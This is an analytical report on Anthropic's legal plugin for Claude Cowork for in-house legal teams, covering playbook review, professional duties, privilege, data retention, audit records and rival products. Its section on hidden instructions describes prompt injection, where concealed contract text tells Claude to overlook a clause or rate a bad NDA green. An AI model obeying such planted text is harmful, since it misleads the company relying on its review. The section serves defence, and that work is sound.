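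Checking definitions and cross-references is a different task from comparing a contract with a playbook, but errors in them can undermine a good redline. For example, Claude might propose a sensible liability cap for Orchard that refers to "Annual Fees" when the contract defines only "Subscription Fees". A team should ask for this check separately before anyone signs.

### Use by Anthropic's lawyers and other teams

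Lawyers are clearly interested in Claude. Anthropic says legal professionals are Cowork's most engaged users, but that covers everything they do in Cowork, not just their work with the plugin, and a few very active lawyers could account for it.

About 20,000 people signed up for an Anthropic webinar on legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026). The article discloses that Bloomberg also sells legal technology. Sign-ups are a better measure of interest than of regular use. In a survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity, which Anthropic cites in its deployment guide, 87 percent of general counsel said their teams used generative AI, up from 44 percent a year earlier. That figure covers products from all vendors, not just Anthropic.

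Anthropic's own lawyers report large time savings:

| Work | Before Claude | With Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Review of marketing material | 2–3 days | 24 hours |
| Privacy impact assessment | About 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Redlining one agreement | Hours | Minutes |

The first row shows how long the marketing department waits, not how long a lawyer works. Marketing staff now check their own drafts with Claude before they send them to the legal team, so some of the work may have moved to them. Mark Pike still reads every blog post. The legal team has also grown from five people in 2023 to almost 100 in August 2026, according to Legal Business, and that growth alone could have shortened the wait.

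The redlining figure is the most relevant to the plugin but the least precise. Anthropic doesn't say how many agreements it measured, how long they were, or how often a lawyer had to correct the result. These workflows also predate the plugin. Pike, who sends the output to lawyers for approval, warned in Anthropic's interview that AI systems can still make things up.

Published figures from outside customers are for products other than the plugin. Anthropic reports that more than 100 active users of GC AI, a legal assistant built on Claude, said they saved an average of 14 hours a week. The users estimated their own savings, and the survey left out people who had stopped using the product. GC AI also adds its own software to Claude, so a lawyer who installs the free plugin can't expect the same result.

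Individual accounts suggest which jobs lawyers try first. The legal technology writer Nicole Black recommended Claude for document review and contract drafting in an article noted by beSpacific's *Claude Legal Is Here, and It's Worth a Closer Look* (2026). Taiar, in *Testing Cowork for Legal Review*, used a separate skill to extract parties, dates, terms and governing law from a small set of company documents. Claude split the work among five agents and put the results in a spreadsheet, with a page number and quotation for every entry. The quotations make errors easier to find, but Taiar doesn't report how many there were.

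Setup may reduce the savings. One practitioner told Bloomberg Government in February that she would have to hire someone to implement the plugin fully. For a small department, a few weeks spent writing a playbook and connecting other software could exceed the time the plugin saves in its first months.

Anthropic advises teams running a pilot to measure how long a job takes before and after they adopt Claude, and how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. These measures are useful for redlines and letters, but they would not reveal a wrong green rating if staff sign green NDAs without a lawyer. During the pilot, a lawyer should therefore also read the green NDAs and record every mistake.

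## What must the lawyers still check, and who is responsible?

If Claude wrongly rates an NDA green and a salesperson signs it, the NDA still binds the company, and the lawyers who set up the process have to answer for it. In the README, Anthropic says the plugin does not give legal advice and asks that licensed attorneys review its analysis before anyone relies on it. Outside the United States, lawyers also have to check the plugin's American defaults. Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, in a copy from 10 February 2026, also makes users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including the messages it sends and the data it changes.

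### Professional duties

Each US state has its own conduct rules for lawyers. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reports that California's supreme court told the state bar in August 2025 to consider guidance on "agentic AI", meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. Cowork fits that description. The bar's trustees approved new guidance on 14 May 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*.

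The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two duties of competence. Lawyers must understand a tool's abilities, data sources, limits and risks before using it, and they must review, verify and correct its output. They must also keep control of strategy, so their review has to cover more than invented facts. With `/review-contract`, for example, Claude suggests which points Orchard Software should insist on and which it can trade. Orchard's lawyer has to decide whether those priorities suit the deal, even if every redline is accurate.

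The State Bar expects closer supervision as a tool becomes more autonomous. Lawyers must not let an agentic system "make substantive legal determinations" without meaningful supervision and review. The State Bar doesn't discuss NDAs, so lawyers could disagree about whether an NDA rated green may go straight to signature.

One argument for acting on a green rating without a lawyer's review is that the lawyers made the decision when they wrote the playbook, and Claude only applied it. That is reasonable for an NDA that meets clear written rules, but less convincing where the rules have gaps or nobody has measured how often green ratings are wrong. Until a team has measured that error rate, a lawyer should read every green report.

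Three other duties affect how a legal department runs the plugin:

- **Supervision:** Managing lawyers should set clear AI policies and train the lawyers and other staff they supervise. This covers a paralegal who runs `/respond`. A salesperson usually reports to someone else, so the legal team should agree limits with the sales department before it shares the plugin.
- **Reassessment:** Lawyers must periodically reassess a tool as it changes. Anthropic has replaced the model behind the plugin several times, so a team should rerun its test NDAs after each change.
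- **Client instructions:** Lawyers must follow a client's restrictions on AI. An in-house lawyer's client is the employer, so the company's own AI policy counts.

California may go further by requiring lawyers to verify every AI output. LawSites reported the proposal in May but described the amendments as far from final. Dent (2026) explains in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* that the proposals would change only the comments that accompany the conduct rules. The public comment period closed on 4 May.

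Other states reach a similar result with less detail. The Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use*, concludes that AI creates no new duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. It cites a 2024 American Bar Association opinion. Lawyers in Dublin or Sydney need to check their own regulator's position.

### What Claude can read

In February, Claude could read, change and permanently delete files in any folder the user shared with Cowork. Anthropic advised users not to share sensitive files, such as financial documents, and suggested that they create a separate working folder and keep backups elsewhere.

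That advice is hard for lawyers to follow because most of their files are sensitive. A practical compromise is to share copies of only the documents needed for one task. To review Beacon Cloud's contract, Orchard's lawyer could share a folder containing the contract and the playbook. Sharing the whole legal drive would also expose Aoife Byrne's grievance file.

California's guidance supports this approach. Under it, lawyers must limit an agentic system's access to email, client files and other internal systems, and must not let it send client information externally without safeguards and human review. Before entering confidential information, they should find out how the product uses and stores it, rather than rely on the vendor's general marketing assurances.

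An existing NDA can also restrict who may see documents. Suppose Orchard's NDA with Harbour Bank allows it to share the bank's documents only with employees, contractors and advisers. Orchard's lawyers should decide whether Anthropic counts as a contractor before anyone gives those documents to Claude.

Cowork can now also run in Anthropic's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude can still reach only the local folders the user has connected, and only while the desktop app is online. But in a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans, so a Team customer with strict rules on data location should check this setting first.

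### Records of Claude's work

During the research preview, a company had little central record of what its lawyers did in Cowork. In a copy of its help page from 27 March 2026, Anthropic said that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a company's compliance software uses to collect records from Claude. Cowork stored conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it. Anthropic told companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

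Syracuse University kept Cowork off because of the missing records, which it called its "most critical concern" in *Claude Cowork*. A company facing a lawsuit would have had a similar problem. If a litigation hold covered its lawyers' conversations with Claude, someone would have had to collect them from individual laptops.

Anthropic has since filled much of this gap, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* shows in a version from late November:

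| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | On the user's computer | On the computer for local sessions, in the user's Claude account for cloud sessions |
| Central access to conversations | None | Enterprise administrators can retrieve them through the Compliance API |
| Central deletion of local history | Not possible | Still not possible |

The records can include prompts, Claude's answers, its use of other tools, the user's identity and the time, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Anthropic introduced this coverage as a beta for Enterprise customers. For sessions on users' own computers, it saves transcripts only while the Compliance API is on. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, advises turning it on before staff get access, because a company can't recover the missing transcripts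 later.

Team and Enterprise customers can also send activity records to their own monitoring software through a standard called OpenTelemetry. These records list the files Claude read or changed and show whether a person approved each action, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. They could help Orchard find out whether anyone approved an email to Beacon before Claude sent it. Anthropic warns that OpenTelemetry doesn't replace an audit log.

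### Business and consumer plans

Pro and Max are consumer plans, even when a lawyer uses them at work. Team and Enterprise have different terms:

| | Pro and Max | Team and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Use for training | If the user allows it, or if Anthropic flags a conversation for safety review | No, unless the company joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program |
| Normal retention | Until the user deletes the conversation | Until the user deletes it, or for a period the company sets on Enterprise |
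| Retention for training | Up to 5 years without identifying details, if the user allows training | None by default |
| Removal after deletion | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Content flagged as breaking Anthropic's rules | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |

These terms come from Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. On all these plans, Anthropic also keeps data connected with a user's feedback for five years. A lawyer who clicks "thumbs up" after a contract review may therefore cause Anthropic to keep material for longer than their company intended.

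A department of two lawyers that tries the plugin on Pro should turn off the training setting and use only invented or public documents. For real contracts, a Team plan is worth the extra cost because its protection against training doesn't depend on each lawyer's settings.

Anthropic's deployment guide for legal teams is inconsistent about whether Enterprise customers can use Cowork with zero retention, meaning Anthropic stores none of their data. Anthropic says in one answer that they can, and in the next that they can't, because Cowork needs stored history to function and the shortest retention period is 30 days. The second answer is more detailed and more plausible. A company that needs zero retention should get a written answer from Anthropic before it uses Cowork.

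On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released another control for Enterprise customers, which lets an administrator stop Claude from reading files and emails with chosen Microsoft Purview labels. Many companies use these labels to mark files "confidential" or "restricted". Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes the feature as a best-effort filter that doesn't replace access controls. It is off by default and covers the Microsoft 365 connector and Claude's Office add-ins. Orchard shouldn't assume that the filter also protects a labelled file that a lawyer saves in a Cowork folder.

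### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose is legal advice. The related work product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a lawsuit.

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected documents a defendant had made with Claude. Prosecutors had charged the defendant, a company executive named Bradley Heppner, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Claude to write reports about possible defence arguments. He later shared them with his defence lawyers, who hadn't asked for them. FBI agents seized about 31 of the documents when they searched his home.

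Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave these main reasons:

- Claude isn't a lawyer, so the exchanges weren't communications between a client and a lawyer.
- Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train Claude on users' data and to disclose the data to others, including regulators.
- Heppner used Claude without direction from the defence lawyers. What mattered was therefore whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether the lawyers later saw the results, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Rakoff thought this point was perhaps closer than the others.
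- The documents weren't work product, because no lawyer had prepared or requested them and they didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy.

The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed privileged information from the lawyers into Claude, he had given up the privilege in it.

An in-house lawyer who uses the plugin is in a stronger position than Heppner was. Heppner used the consumer version of Claude, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026). Anthropic's business terms exclude training on customer data by default, which weakens one of Rakoff's reasons for finding no confidentiality. The lawyer also does or directs the work. Rakoff wrote that Claude "might arguably" have acted like a lawyer's agent if counsel had told Heppner to use it.

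The ruling doesn't settle the question for in-house teams, since Rakoff didn't consider a lawyer's own use or a business account. Another court reached the opposite conclusion the same day in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. The law firm Venable rejects the claim that using AI for legal matters automatically waives privilege in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026).

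The work product doctrine would rarely protect a routine contract review, because nobody expects a lawsuit. To protect its notes on Beacon's liability cap, Orchard would therefore have to show that they were confidential legal advice. The incident brief that Claude prepares after Beacon's data breach is more likely to be protected as work product if Orchard expects litigation and its lawyer ordered the brief.

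Colleagues outside the legal team create a greater risk. An Orchard manager who pasted the general counsel's advice about the breach into a personal Claude account would be doing something close to what Heppner did. Orchard might still argue that the manager had no authority to give up the company's privilege. Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* cites a Supreme Court decision that gives this authority to a company's management, which normally exercises it through officers and directors. A clear rule against personal accounts would be more reliable than that argument.

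Lawyers can also keep better records. When a company withholds documents in a lawsuit, it lists them in a privilege log. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) recommends stating in the log that the company expected the AI tool to keep the material confidential, and that the document either reflects a lawyer's advice or came from work counsel directed. Orchard's lawyer can make that direction easier to prove by putting it in writing before a colleague starts.

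In the deployment guide, Anthropic says that privilege protection depends on access control and data handling. These help show that the work was confidential, but they don't prove that a lawyer directed it or that its purpose was legal advice.

### Hidden instructions in documents

Outsiders can hide instructions to Claude in contracts as well as emails, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a contract might contain text that a human reader would overlook, telling Claude to ignore a harmful clause. Claude is supposed to treat the contract as material to examine, but if the attack succeeded, Claude would follow those instructions.

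Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, in a version from October 2026, explains that an attack requires Claude to be able both to read material from outside the sources the user trusts and to take an action that could harm the user. NDA triage meets the first condition whenever the other side writes the agreement. A team can limit the second by blocking the tools that send email or change files.

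Those limits protect Orchard's files and email better than they protect its contracts. If hidden text led Claude to rate a bad NDA green, and an employee trusted the rating and signed, Orchard would be harmed even though Claude hadn't sent or deleted anything.

Anthropic trains Claude to recognise malicious instructions and scans outside content for them. Claude must also ask before it permanently deletes a file. Even so, Anthropic says the chance of an attack is "non-zero", and it recommends several precautions:

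- Share only the folders and websites that Claude needs.
- Install connectors and plugins only from trusted sources.
- Choose "Manually approve" for sensitive files and for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages.
- Stop a task if Claude opens unexpected files or goes beyond the request.

Anthropic also advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive files or send messages, because nobody may be watching when they run. This is a problem for a scheduled `/brief daily`, because it reads a lawyer's inbox, which anyone can email. A lawyer who still wants the brief each morning should let the scheduled task read email but not send it.

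For NDAs, a lawyer can also paste the agreement into Claude as plain text. This removes formatting such as white lettering, so anyone who reads the pasted text can see the hidden words. It won't help a salesperson who pastes the text without reading it.

### Starting with limited access

Most of these risks grow with the amount of material Claude can access. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends reviewing security and privilege before a pilot, starting with standard documents, and meeting weekly to discuss problems. It advises against piloting Claude on new or high-stakes matters without strong human review. Kozaris and colleagues, who tested the plugin in February, similarly recommended trials on clearly defined problems.

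The plugin now works in ordinary chat, so a team can test it before giving Claude access to a folder. Orchard might proceed like this:

| Stage | What Claude can reach | What a lawyer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old NDAs in chat | One uploaded agreement, with connectors off | Every rating, against the earlier legal review |
| New NDAs in chat | One uploaded agreement, with connectors off | Every report and the agreement itself |
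| Contracts in Cowork | A folder with copies of the contract and playbook | Every redline before it goes to the other side |
| Letters and briefings | Selected email and files, with sending blocked | Every letter, and the sources behind important statements in a brief |

Once the lawyers have read enough new NDAs to estimate how often green ratings are wrong, they could check a random sample of green NDAs instead of all of them. The sample should include agreements from different customers, and the lawyers should enlarge it when Anthropic changes the model or the team changes its playbook. Sampling can reveal a repeated mistake, but it can't undo an NDA the company has already signed. Orchard should therefore keep full review for NDAs with its largest customers, where one missed hiring restriction could do the most damage.

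## How do its abilities compare with those of existing legal software?

Before Anthropic released the February plugin, legal departments could already buy software for most of the same work. The existing products fall into four kinds:

- **Contract-review assistants** compare a contract with a playbook and suggest changes. One of them is GC AI, which runs on Claude.
- **Contract management software** stores a company's contracts and runs their approval, signature and renewal. Ironclad, Agiloft and Juro sell such systems.
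- **General legal assistants**, such as Harvey and Legora, answer legal questions, analyse documents and draft text for law firms and companies.
- **Research services**, such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, search statutes and court decisions.

They overlap most in playbook review, which companies of all four kinds now offer.

### How other products apply a playbook

Harvey's method is close to Anthropic's. A Harvey playbook is a set of rules that define what is acceptable, what needs review and what is unacceptable. Running it on a contract gives one of three results for each rule, according to Harvey's October 2025 guide for Word users. These results correspond roughly to Anthropic's green, yellow and red.

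Claude, by contrast, organises its contract report by clause. A report organised by rule makes a missing clause easier to spot. If Beacon Cloud's contract had no clause on data deletion, Harvey should still report a result for Orchard Software's rule on deletion. With `/review-contract`, Orchard's lawyer relies more on Claude to detect the missing clause.

A GC AI review starts with questions, much as Claude's does. The lawyer states whether the contract is on the company's own form or the other side's, and can add the deal's value, the company's bargaining power or particular concerns, according to GC AI's documentation. GC AI also supplies ready-made playbooks for NDAs, data processing agreements and master services agreements, according to its introduction to playbooks. A department of two lawyers could use one of these on its first day, but it would be applying GC AI's standards for a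 good contract until it wrote its own.

Thomson Reuters' *Use CoCounsel for Microsoft Word for contract review* shows that CoCounsel offers a similar choice between a company's own playbooks and ready-made ones from Practical Law, Thomson Reuters' library of legal guidance. A lawyer who writes a new playbook records the type of agreement and each party's role, according to Thomson Reuters' *Create a playbook*. Recording the roles lets a company keep separate positions for buying and selling, which Anthropic's sample playbook doesn't do.

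CoCounsel can also generate a playbook from an existing contract by extracting the clauses and adding negotiation guidance, according to Thomson Reuters' *Create a custom playbook from a contract*. Harvey's *Contracting*, an index of its help articles, lists a comparable feature. Generating a playbook this way saves a lot of typing, but a signed contract records what a company accepted on one occasion, perhaps under pressure. If Orchard once accepted a three-month liability cap to close an urgent deal and built its playbook from that contract, the software might treat three months as Orchard's standard.

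The specialist products also control who can change the rules. In Juro, only administrators can upload a playbook, according to its help page on AI review in Word. Harvey's *Managing Playbooks*, updated in June 2026, explains that designated managers can edit and publish playbooks and decide who sees them. When someone shares a CoCounsel playbook with the whole organisation, colleagues can read it but can't change it. Orchard can get similar control only by moving its positions from `legal.local.md` into a plugin that an account owner manages.

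### The comparison by function

The table compares the February plugin with products of each kind. Dates in brackets show when a company published or updated the information. The entries from May 2026 come from Anthropic's descriptions of its partners' products, and the others come from the companies' own pages and announcements. A dash means that the product may or may not have the function.

| Function | February plugin | Contract review: GC AI | Contract management: Juro unless noted | Legal assistant: Harvey | Research: CoCounsel unless noted |
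|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA triage | One colour for the whole NDA, with a suggested reviewer (June 2026) | Ready-made NDA playbook | Through playbook review | Through playbook review | Through playbook review |
| Playbook review | Clause by clause, against a text file (June 2026) | Flags departures and explains them | Against an uploaded Word file | One of three results per rule (October 2025) | Against the company's own or ready-made playbooks |
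| Redlines in Word | Through a separate add-in, Claude for Word | Suggested in Word | Review runs in Word | Edits to accept or reject | Revisions inserted in the contract |
| Contract storage and renewals | No storage; reports dates it finds in connected systems (June 2026) | — | Ironclad: contract repository. Docusign: renewal dates and obligations (May 2026) | — | — |
| Case law | None included | — | — | Answers from selected sources (May 2026) | Westlaw, with checks on later decisions (May 2026) |
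| Audit and permissions | Owner controls; session records on Enterprise, in beta | — | Only administrators upload playbooks | Managers control who sees a playbook (June 2026) | Shared playbooks are read-only for colleagues |
| Setup work | Write a settings file and connect other programs (June 2026) | Install an add-in and choose a playbook | Install a plug-in and upload a playbook | Install an add-in and define rules (June 2026) | Choose a playbook or generate one from a contract |
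| Price | Free files, plus a Claude plan from $20 a month | — | Agiloft's Astra: free tier with usage credits | Buyers request a demo | Descrybe: $50 a month (July 2026) |

The plugin compares best with existing legal software in NDA triage. A playbook review shows a lawyer which terms depart from the company's rules. Claude also gives the whole agreement a single colour rating and recommends who should handle it, which a busy department needs to decide first.

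The plugin is weaker at redlining because the February command writes its redlines in a report, and moving them into the contract is a separate step. Anthropic's Word add-in removes that step by making its edits as tracked changes in the document. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, the add-in is in beta and can also work through a document's comments, editing the text each one refers to and writing a reply. The Next Web's *Anthropic brings Claude into Microsoft Word* reports that contract review comes first among the add-in's example uses. One suggested prompt is to make an indemnity mutual and insert standard fallback wording.

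Better instructions can't make up for the plugin's lack of storage. A contract management system keeps a record of each contract, including its end date and notice period. If those records are complete, Orchard can list every contract that will renew in the next four months. The plugin's `/vendor-check` command covers only one supplier at a time, and its daily brief covers only the next 30 days.

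The plugin also has no collection of case law and refers legal research elsewhere. CoCounsel's answers draw on Westlaw, Practical Law and KeyCite, a Thomson Reuters service that shows whether later decisions have overruled or questioned a case.

Price is the hardest row to fill. Harvey's product page, *Word Add-In*, directs buyers to request a demo, and a department would need a quotation to compare its cost with Claude's. Cheaper options are available. Descrybe (2026), a small American research company, charges $50 a month for its full platform. Agiloft offers its AI product, Astra, through a free tier with usage credits and a waiting list, according to a press release that LegalReader published. Agiloft's Astra is unrelated to the OpenAI models of the same name.

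### What buyers and vendors said in February

The plugin's release started an argument about whether legal departments still needed specialist software. Bloomberg Government's report of 4 February covers most of the main positions. Bloomberg sells legal software, so it had an interest in the answer.

Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property company Zillow and sits on the board of the Corporate Legal Operations Consortium, saw a chance to save money. Many large companies already pay for Claude, GPT or Gemini, so their legal teams can build on an existing subscription. Allen compared this with Google and Microsoft products, which the legal department doesn't pay for from its own technology budget. Allen said legal teams pay heavily for "glorified prompts". In Allen's view, some specialist tools add little to the underlying model, and specialist tools can also be restrictive.

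Buyers can test that charge because Anthropic released the plugin's prompts for free. Before renewing a contract-review product, Orchard could run the same five agreements through the product and the plugin, then ask the vendor to explain the differences. Some products do include more than prompts. The Contract Network's, for example, checks each playbook position separately.

Sheena Ferrari, who led legal operations at Fitbit, Zendesk and Snap, doubted that the plugin would save money. She thought implementing it took serious technical knowledge, and that the person she would have to hire was a hidden cost. She also thought specialist vendors had more and better integrations, which she said had cost millions of dollars to develop. She still saw the decision as a choice between building a tool and buying one.

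Setup could cost more than a year's subscription. Suppose Orchard pays $300 a month for Claude, and its lawyers spend 60 hours writing the playbook, connecting other programs and testing the results. If an hour of their time costs the company $100, setup costs $6,000, the same as 20 months of the subscription. Orchard would need some of those hours for Harvey or Juro too, because both need a playbook before they can apply its positions, and the lawyers should also test those products.

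Jenn McCarron, the former Netflix head of legal operations, thought some of the plugin's functions were ahead of what large legal departments had. McCarron said that not every contract software company even offered playbook comparison. But Cowork mainly makes individual employees more productive, and in McCarron's view "it's not a platform". A platform connects more systems, stores information from more data and gives the whole department immediate answers. McCarron co-founded Contracts.ai and so had a stake in the contract software market, but the distinction is sound, because one lawyer reviewing contracts faster doesn't give the general counsel a list of every contract with an uncapped indemnity.

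The vendors were calm in public. Winston Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, said the announcement didn't change the company's strategy and pointed out that Harvey's customers already used Anthropic's models. Andy Wishart, chief product officer at Agiloft, didn't regard the plugin as a direct competitor. Wishart expected Anthropic to treat it as a first version and thought OpenAI or Microsoft might follow.

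Richard Tromans, who writes the Artificial Lawyer blog, thought the plugin could hurt companies that sell basic contract review, most of which aren't publicly traded. The February sell-off of Thomson Reuters and RELX shares therefore seems misplaced, because the plugin couldn't replace their legal databases.

Three weeks later, Gartner similarly concluded in *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork Continues to Complement, Not Displace, Legal-Specific AI Applications* (Audet, Wicks and Friedmann, 2026) that general counsel would still need products made for law. Gartner sells research and advice to companies, including those making this choice.

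### Rivals as suppliers

Anthropic's release of 12 May changed the terms of the argument. Along with the May suite, it brought out connectors to several of the products that investors and journalists had expected the plugin to threaten, as Anthropic's launch post describes:

| Connector | What Claude can do with it |
|---|---|
| Ironclad | Answer questions about the contracts a company stores there |
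| Docusign | Find renewal dates and obligations, and run steps such as drafting and signature |
| Definely | Trace defined terms and cross-references, and show how an edit affects the rest of a contract |
| iManage and NetDocuments | Search a company's document store within the user's permissions |
| Thomson Reuters | Use CoCounsel for research, drafting and review |
| Harvey | Put general legal inquiries and some research questions to Harvey, and analyse the projects stored there |

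Definely's connector could help catch the faulty cross-references and definitions that language models often miss. Definely checks these with fixed rules, so the same contract gives the same result every time.

Anthropic supplies some of the same companies. In February, Thomson Reuters showed a version of CoCounsel that it had rebuilt with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents. A lawyer can now ask Claude a question, and Claude passes it to CoCounsel, which also runs on Anthropic's technology. The lawyer pays Thomson Reuters for the legal material and the checks around the model.

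A connector also doesn't replace the product it connects to. Ironclad's connector is useful only to a company that keeps its contracts in Ironclad. The connectors make Ferrari's complaint about missing integrations weaker than it was in February, but a company that wants the best connectors has to pay for both Claude and the specialist product.

Mark Pike of Anthropic told Bloomberg Government in May that Claude and the vendors' products were "better together". Rudy DeFelice, who advises corporate legal teams at the consultancy Harbor, was less comfortable. He said that several legal AI companies build on Claude and that their features obviously overlap with those of the new plugins. A company like GC AI buys access to the model its product relies on from Anthropic, which gives away a competing product.

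The other people in that report disagreed about how much a general-purpose tool can do. Tommie Tavares-Ferreira, chief strategy officer at Lawtrades, called the release a clear win for in-house teams with little money, because one subscription now helps with many tasks. She still saw a place for specialist tools for work that needs more precision. Zach Posner, whose LegalTech Fund invests in the sector, thought Anthropic might get 80 percent of the way to becoming a proper legal software company and find the last 20 percent hard. He expected that the easiest-to-use product would win.

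Whether Posner's argument holds depends on which 20 percent is missing. The lack of a contract repository may not matter for years to a team that handles routine NDAs, but a repository could be the main thing a company with 5,000 supplier contracts needs. Chris Audet, one of the Gartner analysts, said many clients were asking whether to invest next in a general AI subscription or a legal product, and that there was room for both.

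Between May and October, Anthropic added connectors for more competitors, including Legora, Bloomberg Law and Ivo. In an April study, Ivo had rated its own product well above Claude for Word, but it evidently decided that its customers would want both.

### OpenAI's Astra for Law

Wishart was right about OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI first hired a co-founder of Ironclad to lead its legal business, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*. On 17 September 2026, it launched Astra for Law, which combines its GPT-6 Astra model with instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American law.

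The index is the main difference from Anthropic's plugin. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that the index covers court decisions, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative rulings at more than 230 million web addresses. CourtListener, which also has a Claude connector, supplies the court decisions.

OpenAI tested the effect on 200 research questions from a Vals AI benchmark. Astra for Law answered 54 percent correctly (about 108 questions), while the same model with ordinary web search managed 38.7 percent (about 77). The legal index and instructions together made a large difference, but the system still failed on about 92 questions. Some of those answers may have been partly useful, since the test scores answers on whether they find the right authority and the right passage in it, but a lawyer can't know which answers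 to trust without opening the sources.

Few in-house teams could use OpenAI's Astra for Law at launch. *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the product as a foundation for law firms and legal technology companies. At first only selected firms had access, and OpenAI gave no price or date for the version that software companies can build into their products. Harvey and Legora are among the planned customers, so an in-house lawyer may first use Astra for Law through one of those assistants. The index covers American law, so it wouldn't help Orchard's Dublin office with an Irish employment claim.

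OpenAI's work with individual law firms comes closer to `/review-contract`. At Sullivan & Cromwell, a tool built on ChatGPT Enterprise uses the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected earlier agreements to help review a new deal and propose redlines. The February plugin also uses a playbook, but it has no step for finding similar deals the company has already signed. Orchard could ask Claude to find them if its old contracts were in a connected folder.

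OpenAI also made ChatGPT for Word generally available that day and released 26 plugins from legal software companies. According to *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026), the Ironclad plugin lets ChatGPT search a company's contracts in plain language. Anthropic had offered nearly the same thing since May.

### Microsoft's Copilot for Legal

For most in-house teams, Microsoft's product is the closer rival. Microsoft introduced its forerunner, a contract-review agent called Legal Agent, as an early-access feature on 30 April (Chauhan, 2026, *Word*). It released the full Copilot for Legal, with more than 20 legal skills, on 15 October. Ambrogi (2026) notes in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* that Google had launched a legal version of Gemini Enterprise in August, and that Microsoft was the fourth large AI company to enter the market in five months.

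Copilot for Legal does much of what the February plugin does. It compares agreements with a playbook, drafts from approved templates and identifies terms that need attention. When it redlines a contract, Copilot determines how a clause should change and Word makes the edit as an ordinary tracked change, which keeps the formatting. Copilot can also extract commitments and deadlines from a set of contracts. It can trace related agreements to work out which terms still apply, a function the February plugin lacks.

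According to *Microsoft Copilot for Legal* (Lamiroy, 2026), the product has two parts. The part for Word is on by default in the desktop program. Users have to add the other part to Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's tool for longer tasks, which shares a name with Anthropic's Cowork. Copilot Cowork chooses among several AI models, including Claude, so a company that buys from Microsoft may still use Claude for some of the work.

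Microsoft charges no separate licence fee for its tool, but each user needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and usage credits apply. A company that already pays for Copilot can try the tool before buying anything from Anthropic or a specialist vendor. This supports Allen's argument about existing subscriptions, although here the saving comes from Microsoft's tool, not Anthropic's.

Microsoft reported that more than 1,800 early-access users generated nearly 100,000 edits in about six months and kept roughly seven in ten. That is only about 55 edits per user, or nine a month, so many of them probably tried the tool on a few contracts and didn't use it every day. The share of edits kept also doesn't measure how often Copilot missed clauses it should have changed. Neither do Microsoft's internal tests, which scored the edits for fluency, conciseness and relevance. Ambrogi notes that Microsoft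 released no results from an independent legal benchmark.

Specialist vendors have responded by making their products work with several AI assistants. Harvey, Legora, iManage, NetDocuments, Relativity, Everlaw and Descrybe all now connect to Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. A company can keep its document store and change the AI model, so connectors are a weaker reason to choose Anthropic than they were in May. Joel Hron, chief technology officer at Thomson Reuters, told Riley that "the value is not in connectivity alone" and that lawyers also need reliable legal material and governance. Thomson Reuters has an interest in saying so because it sells both, but the spread of connectors supports his point.

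### Which February gaps have closed

Most of the plugin's shortcomings in February concerned Claude and Cowork more than the instructions themselves, and Anthropic has worked on nearly all of them:

| Gap in February | Change since then | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork ran only on Apple computers | Versions for Windows, Linux, phones and the web | Closed, though some versions are in beta |
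| Redlines needed a separate step to reach Word | Claude for Word enters tracked changes | Closed for lawyers who add it |
| Few links to legal software | More than 60 legal connectors added since May | Mostly closed, but commercial products need their own subscriptions |
| No central record of Cowork sessions | Compliance API covers Cowork, in beta | Partly closed, on Enterprise only |
| No case law | Connectors to research services | Closed only through other products |
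| Setup takes time and skill | Setup interview in the May suite; ready-made artifacts | Partly closed |
| No contract repository | Connectors to contract management software | Open |

Anthropic's current help page on Cowork for organisations lists a wider choice of computers. Team customers can use Cowork on the web and on phones in beta, but on Enterprise an owner has to enable it.

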